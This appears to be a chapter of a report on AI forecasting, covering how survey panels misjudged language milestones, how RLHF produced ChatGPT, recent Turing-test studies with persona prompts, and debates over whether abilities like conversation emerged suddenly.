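The table compares the two panels on some language and coding milestones. The dates are the medians Alexander used, and the third column gives the answers of the other half of the 2016 panel. The last column gives Alexander's judgement.

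| Milestone | 2016 panel: even chance by | 2016 panel: chance by 2026 | 2022 panel: even chance by | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 25% | 2025 | 2023 |
| Simple factual questions, better than an expert | 2021 | 50% | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Open-ended factual questions, better than an expert | 2026 | 50% | 2027 | 2022 |
| Questions without definite answers | 2026 | 40% | 2032 | 2022 |
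| Simple Python programs | 2026 | 50% | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribing speech as well as a person | 2026 | 65% | 2027 | 2022 |
| Translating as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 50% | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Best-selling novel or story | 2046 | 1% | 2032 | Not by 2023 |

The 2022 panel had six more years of evidence and did much worse. By the time Alexander wrote, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the panel expected and none later. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. It also failed to recognise some things that had already happened. A program called Pluribus beat leading poker professionals in 2019, including a winner of the World Series of Poker, but the panel expected AI to become good enough to win that tournament in 2027.

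### Does the wording explain it?

Changes to the questions cannot explain the difference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) confirms that the 32 milestones stayed the same apart from minor edits. The organisers deliberately kept those that AI might already have reached.

That decision might have confused respondents who knew about Pluribus. They could have assumed that the poker question meant something harder, since nobody would ask them to forecast something that had already happened. Alexander tested this explanation by looking at five milestones that, in his judges' view, ChatGPT was the first to reach. No public system had met them during the survey, so they could not have caused the same confusion. The panel's median waiting times were still between about four and ten years.

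The survey's definition of "feasible" makes these misses slightly worse. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system that met it within a year. OpenAI released such a system in November 2022, so the milestones were presumably already feasible when people answered the survey, and the correct waiting time was zero.

Wording explains part of the 2016 panel's apparent success. Alexander's date of 2023 for the essay came from the respondents who supplied years. Those who supplied probabilities gave a date of 2036, which would have made the panel look much too cautious. The effect was even larger for broader questions. In the same survey, the combined forecast for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but for machines that could do every *occupation* it was 2138. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting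 and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

The milestones also left room for disagreement about what counted. Levermore and Alexander, judging within months of each other, disagreed about whether the essay milestone had been met, although both had seen ChatGPT. A strict 2022 respondent might have thought that "better than an expert" required more reliability than ChatGPT had. By that standard, the panel's forecasts could be correct for some of the nine early arrivals, but probably not all.

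Alexander suggests that many respondents had no detailed forecast and used a number of years to express how hard a task sounded. For questions without definite answers, the median forecast was ten years away in both 2016 and 2022. If every milestone had followed this pattern, the predicted dates would have become six years later between the surveys. The median change was three years, halfway between that and respondents keeping their original dates. Some delay was reasonable for tasks on which little had happened, such as folding laundry, but it made no sense for language after GPT-3. A respondent who always said AI was "about seven years" from writing an essay would have seemed brilliant in 2016 and poor in 2022, despite being no less skilled at forecasting.

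The contrast between the panels exaggerates how much researchers' judgement declined, because the 2016 panel was partly lucky. The 2022 panel was wrong on most questions under any reasonable reading of them. Forecasting tournaments on exam-style benchmarks also underestimated language models in this period.

### Meeting ChatGPT

When ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, many NLP researchers were about to meet at one of their largest conferences. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalls people there asking, "Is this going to be the last NLP conference?" He told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems his colleagues were working on had disappeared in a day. "I didn't predict it," Callison-Burch said. "I don't think anyone did." He was less shaken, though, because he had already been through the same experience with GPT-3.

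AI Impacts ran its survey again in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents. The forecast date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people had barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but in the new survey it fell to 2047. The dates for the 32 specific milestones came forward by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later.

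## ChatGPT and the Turing tests that followed, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI finished training the language model behind ChatGPT in early 2022, several months before the public first used it and before either of that year's surveys of researchers. The model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, which succeeded GPT-3. Much of what users noticed about it came from a short extra stage of training on people's judgements.

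### Teaching a text predictor to answer

GPT-3 learned to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a request is not always an answer. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 responded with similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old, which would have been a good prediction on a web page full of exercises.

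OpenAI's researchers changed this behaviour in three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on these examples. Training a model on instructions paired with good answers is called instruction tuning.
2. The tuned model wrote several answers to each of a new set of prompts, and contractors ranked them from best to worst. A second neural network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give any answer a score.
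3. The language model answered more prompts and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm then adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

The last two steps are known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability:

chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

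If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the network's scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' rankings as well as possible. The network can then score far more answers than the contractors would have time to read. The language model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates, so the researchers deducted points when the language model's predictions moved too far from those it made after the first step.

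Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. That rate fell to about 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt containing examples of well-followed instructions, so prompting could close part of the gap without further training.

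The contractors judged how well each answer served the user, and GPT-3 often lost because it didn't do what the user asked. Their preference for the small model therefore doesn't show that it was more capable than GPT-3, which was a hundred times its size.

### Ability, elicitation and access

This extra training was mostly elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. It took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and OpenAI described it as unlocking abilities that were hard to reach with prompts alone. ChatGPT's developers used nearly the same method, but their contractors also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

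The distinction between gaining an ability and eliciting an existing one is blurry in conversation. Answering the question, staying on the subject and admitting a mistake are part of conversing well, so a model that does these things only after tuning has arguably gained an ability. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because a new ability usually requires a large and expensive training run, while elicitation is cheap and can happen as soon as somebody thinks of a way to do it. A forecaster who judged GPT-3 by its raw output in 2021 would have underestimated what people could already have got it to do.

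New abilities also played some part, since GPT-3.5 was newer than the 2020 GPT-3 model and had been trained on a lot of computer code.

The third change was access. Until late 2021, programmers had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3. ChatGPT was a free web page with a box to type in, and a million people signed up within five days. Members of the team that built it told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the same basic models had been available to programmers for almost a year. Easier access can surprise millions of people even when the technology hasn't improved, and this explains some of the shock of December 2022.

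OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to say that it was an AI, so it would have failed a Turing test as soon as a judge asked whether it was human. Its popularity did not show that it could pass one. Researchers had to tell the models to pretend to be human to find out what they could do.

### Forty-five ways to impersonate a person

In 2023 an online game called *Human or Not* let people chat for two minutes and then guess whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players recognised 60% of the bots. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, point out that this figure is hard to interpret because players had only 20 seconds for each message and had to show they were human while judging whether their partner was. The game also had no weak chatbot to check whether players were paying attention.

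Jones and Bergen ran a two-party test on their own website, where the judge had five minutes and no task other than judging. They analysed 4,730 games. The machines were ELIZA and 45 combinations of a language model, a prompt and a setting for how randomly the model chose its words. The software delayed the machines' messages so that their speed would not give them away.

A successful impersonation needed both a capable model and a good prompt. GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% to 49.7%, depending mainly on the prompt. The best prompt described a young, slightly sassy person who typed in lower case, spelled badly, knew little and was "not even really going to try" to convince anyone. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 passed only 14% of the time, although it played just 28 games. ELIZA passed 22% of the time, more often than every version of GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4.

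In the 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 had a pass rate of 50%, close to GPT-4's 54%. Jones and Bergen had predicted a clear difference between the two models but found none. A year earlier, GPT-3.5 had reached 20% with its best prompt. The new judges were probably not much easier to fool, because the rates for ELIZA and humans hardly changed. A revised prompt, a later version of GPT-3.5 and some luck are more likely explanations. Anyone who used the pass rate as a general measure of ability would have concluded that GPT-3.5 had almost caught up with GPT-4, although GPT-4 was far better at most other things.

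### A person and a machine side by side

The three-party test was much more conclusive. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates from their own university and 158 paid online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as the human competing against the machine. The judge sent the first message in each conversation and had at most five minutes before choosing which of the two was human.

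Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, one of two prompts. In the shorter one, they told the model it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and included some background facts. In the longer one, they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. They had chosen this persona and these models after trying five prompts and seven models.

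The version of the study published in May 2026 adds a 15-minute test. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Three-party, 5 minutes | Three-party, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Two-party | Two-party | Three-party | Three-party |
| Judges | Volunteers | Paid online workers | Undergraduates and paid online workers | Paid online workers |
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
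| GPT-3.5, persona | 20% (best prompt) | 50% | — | — |
| GPT-4, persona | 49.7% (best prompt) | 54% | — | — |
| GPT-4o, no persona | — | — | 21% | — |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | — | — | 36% | — |
| GPT-4.5, persona | — | — | 73% | — |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | — | — | 38% | — |
| Llama 3.1, persona | — | — | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5, persona | — | — | — | 59% |
| Humans | 66% | 67% | — | — |

Most of the difference in the table between GPT-4.5's 73% and GPT-4o's 21% comes from the prompt rather than from an advance in the model. Only GPT-4.5 had the persona, and without it GPT-4.5 scored 36%. In an earlier two-party test, GPT-4o with a persona had reached 77%.

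The undergraduates were better judges than the online workers, mistaking Llama with the persona for the human 45% of the time rather than 65%, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about lunch spots on campus. They still judged GPT-4.5, rather than their fellow student, to be the human in 69% of games.

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked the kind of question Turing had imagined, testing knowledge or reasoning, in only 12%. The most accurate judges were the few who typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or used a known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions. In 1991 Joseph Weintraub had recommended gibberish as the way to expose his own Loebner Prize-winning program.

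### Reading conversations and taking part in them

In October 2026, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reported 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges across six tasks, including captioning images and naming the main colour in a picture. In most of the tests, the judge looked at a finished answer or conversation and could not ask anything.

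*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a 2025 draft of the study by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports that judges of conversations correctly labelled the human side 66% of the time and the machine side 47%. When two copies of BlenderBot, from the family of chatbots that lost to Kuki in 2020 after praising Hitler, talked to each other, judges called them human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they did for two real people. ChatGPT did slightly worse than BlenderBot overall, so the test can't be a good guide to progress in conversation.

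Zhang and colleagues also ran a live three-party test on a mobile app, in which judges asked their own questions. The judges identified GPT-3.5 every time. It sometimes gave itself away by replying that it was an AI program and could not discuss politics, and differences in the length and timing of its messages may also have helped. In a second live test, which used a Llama model with its safeguards disabled, judges made mistakes, though fewer as the conversation went on. GPT-3.5 therefore failed partly because it was trained to be an honest and cautious assistant, so its failure was weak evidence of how well a language model could imitate a person if its developers wanted it to.

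Machines can sometimes distinguish people from chatbots better than human judges can. The team trained a simple statistical classifier on labelled sentences from people and machines. Given one sentence at a time, it correctly identified 65% of the human sentences and 67% of the machine ones. BlenderBot was the easiest chatbot for it to detect. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on many labelled examples, while most human judges had seen none. When both had equally few examples, they judged conversations about equally well.

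Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, describes an experiment in which seven chatbots acting as judges detected only three AI participants in 98 tests.

### Did the machines really pass?

A 50% pass mark is doubtful in two-party tests, because judges in 2024 took GPT-4 for a human significantly less often than they did real people. The result supports only the modest conclusion that people could not reliably recognise GPT-4 in one-on-one conversation.

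The three-party format deals with this problem, but failing to find a difference from 50% still does not prove that there is none. Undergraduates chose Llama as the human in 49 of 108 games, and the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 36% to 55%. At the lower end, judges would be identifying the machine correctly nearly two times in three. GPT-4.5's result does not have this weakness because its rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

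Turing's forecast concerned how often judges make the wrong choice. One could still object that a machine chosen as the human 73% of the time is distinguishable from people, because anyone who knew the result could bet against the more convincing partner. That doesn't affect the forecast, and Jones and Bergen answer, rightly it seems, that some people would also beat most others at seeming human.

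The persona resembles Eugene Goostman's invented character, and a sullen teenager who doesn't know much is a convenient role for a machine. But a persona is less able to lower a judge's standards when the judge is also talking to a real person on the other half of the screen. ELIZA also had a protective role, and judges chose it as the human well under 50% of the time. The result still depends on people's expectations. Some judges chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic and they thought an AI would be polite. The same model with the same prompt might do worse as people learn how chatbots imitate them.

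Conversation length is a more serious concern, because judges in the five-minute games tended to do better against Llama when they talked for longer. Jones and Bergen designed the 15-minute test to check this. Its judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages but still chose Llama as the human 56% of the time and GPT-5 59%. Llama's rate among online workers had been 65% in the shorter games, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Jones and Bergen did not repeat the longer test with undergraduates, the more discerning group, and they acknowledge that tests lasting an hour or more might be harder to pass. The two-hour interviews in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet would be a much more demanding test.

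Evidence is mixed on whether trained judges would do better. In 2023, people who knew more about language models were somewhat more accurate, as were people who had played more games. Knowledge made no difference in 2024 or in the three-party tests. When Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts to judge finished answers, the experts were better than others at recognising machines but no better at recognising people. Brief practice with feedback produced only a small improvement, which may have been due to chance. None of these experiments put experienced interrogators in a live three-party test against the best models with money at stake. If such interrogators consistently identified the machine, that would show that its imitation had detectable flaws, but it would not affect Turing's 1950 forecast, which was about an average judge.

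Christoph Bartneck, Diane Proudfoot and colleagues made the most thorough case in 2025 that earlier studies had not run Turing's test. Turing first described a game in which a judge tries to tell a woman from a man pretending to be one, then asked whether the judge would go wrong as often with a machine in the man's place. On this reading, the judges' error rate with a machine should be compared with their error rate in the game between a man and a woman. Bartneck's group ran both games without a time limit, using GPT-4 Turbo as the machine. All but one of the judges identified the machine.

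Their procedure is closer to the opening pages of Turing's paper, but it doesn't necessarily set a higher standard. If judges could usually tell the man from the woman, a machine could pass by fooling them well under 50% of the time. Dropping the time limit, however, makes the test harder than the one in Turing's forecast, which specified five minutes. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo, as they used it, could not pass as human under patient questioning. But that model is older than GPT-4.5, so the result doesn't contradict the later ones, and only a test of newer models under the same rules could show whether the objection still holds.

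### A question tied to a contest that had ended

The forecasting site Metaculus faced the same disagreements when it had to define "weakly general" AI. In 2020, besides the question about Kurzweil's bet, it asked when the first such AI would become publicly known. A single system had to score well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, score highly on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, and learn an old Atari game from the screen. It also had to reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award, its unclaimed prize for success in text.

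By then the Loebner Prize had held its last contest. Forecasters therefore had to predict both what machines would be able to do and which experiment other people would accept as a substitute. The contest's 25-minute rounds had also been longer than those in either of Jones and Bergen's three-party tests. In 2025 it was equally reasonable to say that GPT-4.5 had met the spirit of the condition or that nobody had run the required test.

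The question was still open in mid-2025, after GPT-4.5's result. Such a question can stay open because no one has connected the four abilities in one system or paid for a suitable panel of judges, so it is easy to misread as evidence that machines still can't hold a human-like conversation.

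## Whether the change was sudden

The old chatbot contests and the new Turing tests both produced pass rates, so we can put them in one series and estimate how many years ahead of the earlier trend the language models came. AI Impacts' method is to divide the gain by the earlier yearly rate of improvement and subtract the years that passed.

### The jump in pass rates

The pass rate rose from 25% for Elbot in 2008 to 33.3% for Eugene Goostman in 2014, or about 1.39 percentage points a year. GPT-4 reached 49.7% with its best prompt in Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment, and GPT-4.5 reached 73% in 2025.

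GPT-4: (49.7 − 33.3) ÷ 1.39 − 9 ≈ 3 years

GPT-4.5: (73 − 33.3) ÷ 1.39 − 11 ≈ 18 years

AI Impacts counts a jump of ten years or more ahead of the old trend as a discontinuity. By that rule, GPT-4 was close to the trend and GPT-4.5 was well ahead of it.

Neither figure is very reliable. Rounding Goostman's score to 33% changes 18 years to 19. The small sample behind Elbot's 25% is a bigger problem, since it was three judges out of twelve. If Elbot had fooled two, the earlier trend would have been twice as steep, GPT-4 would have come three years late, and GPT-4.5 would have been only three years early. If it had fooled four, it would have matched Goostman's score, and the formula would have required dividing by zero.

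The starting date matters just as much. ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot, passed in 22% of 171 games in the 2023 experiment. If that is a fair estimate of what a chatbot could do in 1966, pass rates rose by only 11 points in the 48 years to 2014. At that rate, GPT-4 came 60 years early and GPT-4.5 came 157 years early, which AI Impacts would class as a large discontinuity.

The prompt can even reverse the answer. Without its persona, GPT-4.5 scored 36%, which is nine years behind the trend from 2008 to 2014. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) found that neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA when they had no persona. Taken at face value, GPT-4o's 21% and ELIZA's 23% would mean that chatbots made no progress between 1966 and 2024, which is hard to believe for anyone who has used both programs.

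The formats also differ, since GPT-4's test was two-party and Elbot's and GPT-4.5's were three-party. Even within the GPT-4.5 experiment, the result is 15 years early by the undergraduates' verdicts and 19 years early by the online workers'. The series has no entry between 2014 and 2023, so it could not show whether any improvement in those years was steady or abrupt.

### Ratings in Amazon's contest

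The Alexa Prize offers a second series. In the months before the judged finals, Amazon asked members of the public to rate the bots from 1 to 5, which gives much larger samples. Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize winner is the University of California Davis* reports an average rating of 3.2 in the 2018 semifinals, up 10% on 2017, which implies about 2.9 for 2017. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, by Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, gives 3.47 for the 2020 semifinals. If ratings had kept rising by about 0.29 points a year, they would have reached that level in 2019, a year earlier.

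After that the ratings fell. The best bot's average rating over a week was 3.71 in 2020 and 3.56 in 2021. *Advancing open domain dialog* reports 3.50 for 2023, although Amazon had given the teams a language model with 20 billion parameters. Anyone relying on this series would have concluded that chatbots got slightly worse between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

Amazon kept the 2020 winner of its Alexa Prize running in 2021 as a fixed point of comparison, and the bot's rating dropped by 9.7%. In *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2021) suggest that users had come to expect more, though they add that the bot's information was out of date. They also asked outside raters to score 930 of the conversations. A third of the users had given the top rating of 5, but the outside raters gave it to only 3% of the conversations, and the correlation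 between the two sets of ratings was just 0.21.

The yearly averages also hid a real jump. In 2021 Amazon supplied every team with a neural network that could generate replies. This gave the teams a much better starting point, and first-week ratings were 37% higher than in the previous contest. By the end of the semifinals, ratings were 4.1% lower than a year earlier. Hu and colleagues say that many teams had spent the contest trying risky research ideas, and that one had replaced much of its reliable scripted dialogue.

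The finals don't settle whether the change was sudden either, because only one team did unusually well in 2020. Emora scored 3.81, compared with 3.1 in 2018. Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020) gives the second and third teams' ratings as 3.17 and 3.14, about the same as the 2017 winner's 3.17.

### SSA and perplexity

SSA, the share of sensible and specific replies, measures conversation better than either of these, but there are no SSA scores from earlier years because Adiwardana and colleagues scored all their chatbots at about the same time. Meena's 79% was 23 points above Mitsuku and Cleverbot, but we can't convert that lead into years without knowing how fast earlier chatbots had been improving.

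How early Meena came depends on where chatbots started in 1966. If their SSA rose steadily from zero that year to 56% in 2019, Meena was about 21 years early. If it started at 35%, the score of a trivial program that answered "I don't know" or "ok", Meena was about 57 years early. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, because the experiment did not include ELIZA.

Perplexity has a proper history. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on an older standard collection called Penn Treebank. They wanted to separate two causes of improvement, bigger models and better methods. To do this they began with a scaling law and added the passage of time:

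loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Here A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the results. "Effective" parameters and data grow exponentially with the year of publication even when the real numbers stay the same. A model from 2020 therefore has more effective parameters than a 2015 model with the same real number, because its designers knew how to use them better.

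Ho and colleagues estimated from the fit that the computing power needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). They then looked for a break by letting the rate differ before and after a chosen year. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was usually small when they split the data at other years from 2016 to 2020. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but warned that their data were too noisy to rule out a modest one.

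The transformer appeared in 2017, so it is the obvious candidate for a sudden change. Ho and colleagues estimate that it cut the computing power needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. At one halving every eight months, a factor of 7.2 equals just under two years of progress in methods, and even a factor of 46 equals less than four. The transformer was an important invention, but the gain was well short of ten years of progress.

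Computing power was growing at the same time, doubling about every six months. Growth in parameters and data accounts for about 93% of the predicted improvement between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues also sketch a sharp rise in computing power around 2018 and 2019, after which growth returned to its earlier rate. Any abrupt change in these years was probably in spending on computing power.

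This series is much better evidence than the verdicts of twelve judges, although few of its results date from before 2017 and the models split text into tokens differently.

| Measure | Earlier trend | New result | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 1.39 points a year, 2008–2014 | GPT-4, 49.7% in 2023 | 3 |
| Pass rate | 1.39 points a year, 2008–2014 | GPT-4.5 with persona, 73% in 2025 | 18 |
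| Pass rate | 1.39 points a year, 2008–2014 | GPT-4.5 without persona, 36% in 2025 | −9 |
| Pass rate, starting with ELIZA | 0.24 points a year, 1966–2014 | GPT-4.5 with persona, 73% in 2025 | 157 |
| Average public rating, Alexa Prize | 0.29 points a year, 2017–2018 | 3.47 in 2020 | −1 |
| SSA | Unknown | Meena, 79% in 2020 | Cannot be calculated |
| Perplexity | Computing power needed halves every 8 months | Transformer, a 7.2-fold saving | 2 |

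The perplexity result deserves the most weight because it rests on hundreds of models and a decade-long trend. It suggests that the ability to predict text improved very quickly but without a large break from that trend. The pass rate may have jumped, but this would not meet AI Impacts' test for a robust discontinuity because there was no established trend to compare it with.

### How steady improvement can look sudden

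A steady fall in perplexity is compatible with a pass rate that stays low for years and then shoots up. Suppose a judge decides that the partner is a machine as soon as one reply gives it away. If each reply succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of surviving n replies is

chance of passing = pⁿ

| Success per reply | Chance of surviving 10 replies | Chance of surviving 30 replies |
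|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 97% | 74% | 40% |

Raising a chatbot's success rate per reply from 80% to 97% may take years of steady progress, but it raises the chance of passing a ten-reply test from about 11% to about 74%. On longer tests, the rise comes later and is steeper. An even chance of passing requires a success rate of 93.3% per reply on a test of ten replies, and 99.65% on a test of 200, which is a plausible number for a two-hour interview. Two people who agree about how fast chatbots are improving can therefore disagree by years about when one will "pass the Turing test" if they have different tests in mind.

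In the Meena experiment, judges found 68% of Cleverbot's replies sensible, 72% of Mitsuku's and 97% of people's. If a single senseless reply meant failing a contest, Cleverbot would get through ten replies 2% of the time, Mitsuku 4% and a person 74%. An improvement from Cleverbot's level to Mitsuku's would hardly show in the results, and nearly all of the visible progress would come after Mitsuku's level.

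Real judges are more forgiving than this, since ELIZA could not have reached 22% if a single odd reply had always exposed it. The 15-minute test is a better check because its judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages as those in the five-minute games. Online workers chose Llama as the human 65% of the time in the shorter games. If every message carried the same independent risk of exposing Llama, that rate should have fallen to about 0.65³, or 27%, in the longer games, but it fell only to 56%.

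There are at least two likely reasons for this. A persona that seems human for the first few messages may keep seeming human. In a three-party test, the judge also has to choose which participant is human, so the real person's odd replies help the machine. The formula explains why a pass rate can stay flat while a chatbot improves, but it can't be used to calculate the pass rate from the improvement, or the reverse.

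### The argument over emergent abilities

Researchers have also argued about whether language models improve suddenly on exams, arithmetic and other tests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so extrapolating from the small models' results could not have predicted it.

The examples came from several companies' models. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters. On an exam with questions from 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

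The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3's developers reasonably suggested that the network's design or training task might be the cause, and proposed a model that read text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without such a change.

The same survey contains evidence against sudden change. On six tasks where accuracy stayed near chance in small models, the probability those models gave to the correct answer was already rising, so the accuracy score hid the improvement. But the rising probability did not explain why accuracy rose sharply when it did, or make it possible to predict the model size at which it would.

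Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built their explanation on the repeated-success formula. If a model's loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly with size, then

chance that one token is correct = e^(−loss)

chance that all L tokens are correct = e^(−L × loss)

A smooth fall in loss therefore produces a much steeper rise in the share of long answers that are completely correct.

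They tested this on GPT-3's multiplication and addition. In one test they replaced the all-or-nothing score, and in another they kept it but wrote many more questions. On the larger test, even the smallest models did better than chance. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions, so part of the apparent jump came from tests that were too short to detect a weak ability.

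Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported there appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that marked multiple-choice answers right or wrong. This suggests that the scoring rules produced the jumps, but it would be more convincing if we knew the share of all results that used those rules. If most tests used them, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The better evidence is that the jumps disappeared when the team rescored Google's LaMDA models on the same tasks with a graded measure.

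### Jumps that survive a better measure

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think this work had fully ruled out emergence. In the most useful reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same text and gave them twelve tests. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

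On eight of the twelve tests, including reading comprehension and trivia, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two collections of exams and two sets of mathematical word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of about 9, and then began to climb. The turning point was almost the same for all four, although they were in two languages and had different answer formats.

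The exam results kept this shape on a graded measure, so the scoring rule doesn't fully explain it. Du and colleagues thought the four tests were harder. A model may have to learn several easier things before it can make any progress on a difficult exam, and until then even a graded score would show no improvement.

Loss is fairly predictable, so once a developer knows the turning point from one model, they can estimate when another will reach it. But the first team to reach it gets no warning from the exam scores. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to the study's text and tokenizer, so another developer could not simply reuse it.

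Chance also affects whether and when a model gains an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared training runs that differed only in the random numbers they started from. One task was to continue a sequence that counted from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8. Among the smaller models, some runs learned to answer 9 and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs succeeded. The ability appeared at different points in training, though earlier on average in larger models.

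Averaging across training runs can hide all-or-nothing differences between models. Suppose an ability appears in two runs out of ten at one size, five at the next and ten at the next. The average rises gradually from 20% to 50% to 100%, although each model either has the ability or lacks it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports two separate clusters of models, which fits this pattern. A company that trains only one very large model sees a single outcome and may mistake luck for an effect of size.

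*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on several graded measures at once, including the length and variety of the words a model produced. The models were small, though, and a sudden change in vocabulary is very different from a sudden ability to hold a conversation.

Part of the disagreement is about what "emergence" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) separates the claim that an ability improved sharply from the claim that nobody trained the model for it. A chatbot's ability to discuss almost anything fits the second claim, and it could have developed gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump remains under a different measure, different questions and a different prompt. GPT-4.5's jump in the Turing test disappears when the model has no persona, so it fails the prompt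 check.

### Which measure matters to the user

Jumps on threshold measures still matter. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, so getting the other digits right doesn't help the caller. For tasks like this, the all-or-nothing score describes what the user gets, while the graded score is mainly useful to the engineer.

Whether one bad reply ruins a conversation, as one wrong digit ruins a phone number, depends on what the user wants from it. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. For a swindler impersonating someone's nephew, one bad reply can ruin the attempt. But most of ChatGPT's users did not need it to pass as human, so it could be worth using even if some of its replies were bad.

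The accuracy a chatbot needs to be worth using is also a threshold, but it differs between people. Suppose it takes ten minutes to find an answer yourself and two minutes to check a chatbot's. Asking the chatbot first saves time on average if it is right more than 20% of the time. If checking takes eight minutes, it has to be right more than 80% of the time. As a chatbot improves, it becomes worth using for one task after another, which should make demand grow gradually. Releasing it on a free web page can compress that growth into a few weeks, because people discover all at once the uses that had become worthwhile over several years.

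A forecaster therefore needs a graded measure to track how fast the machine is improving, and a threshold for how good it has to be before anyone changes their behaviour.

### Predicting a jump before it happens

If some abilities do appear abruptly, forecasters can only hope to find an earlier sign of them. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for one in the published scores of about 100 public models, without training new ones. The method assumes that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences between models on many tests. Developers differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into those abilities, but a given level of ability should lead to the same performance whoever built the model.

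Ruan found that several supposedly emergent results followed a smooth S-shaped curve that could be predicted from smaller models. Ruan also used the scores of models such as GPT-4 on simpler tests to predict how well they would carry out tasks as agents.

An S-curve is easy to mistake for a jump. As ability grows in equal steps, a score on a typical S-curve passes through 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. A forecaster can estimate the later scores from the first three, even though those look like failure, if the test is long enough. Telling 0.7% from 1.8% would take something like a thousand questions. The method also works only if future models follow the same curve, and they might not if they are trained in a new way. It gives the level of ability at which a score will rise, so predicting the date requires a separate forecast of how fast ability will grow.

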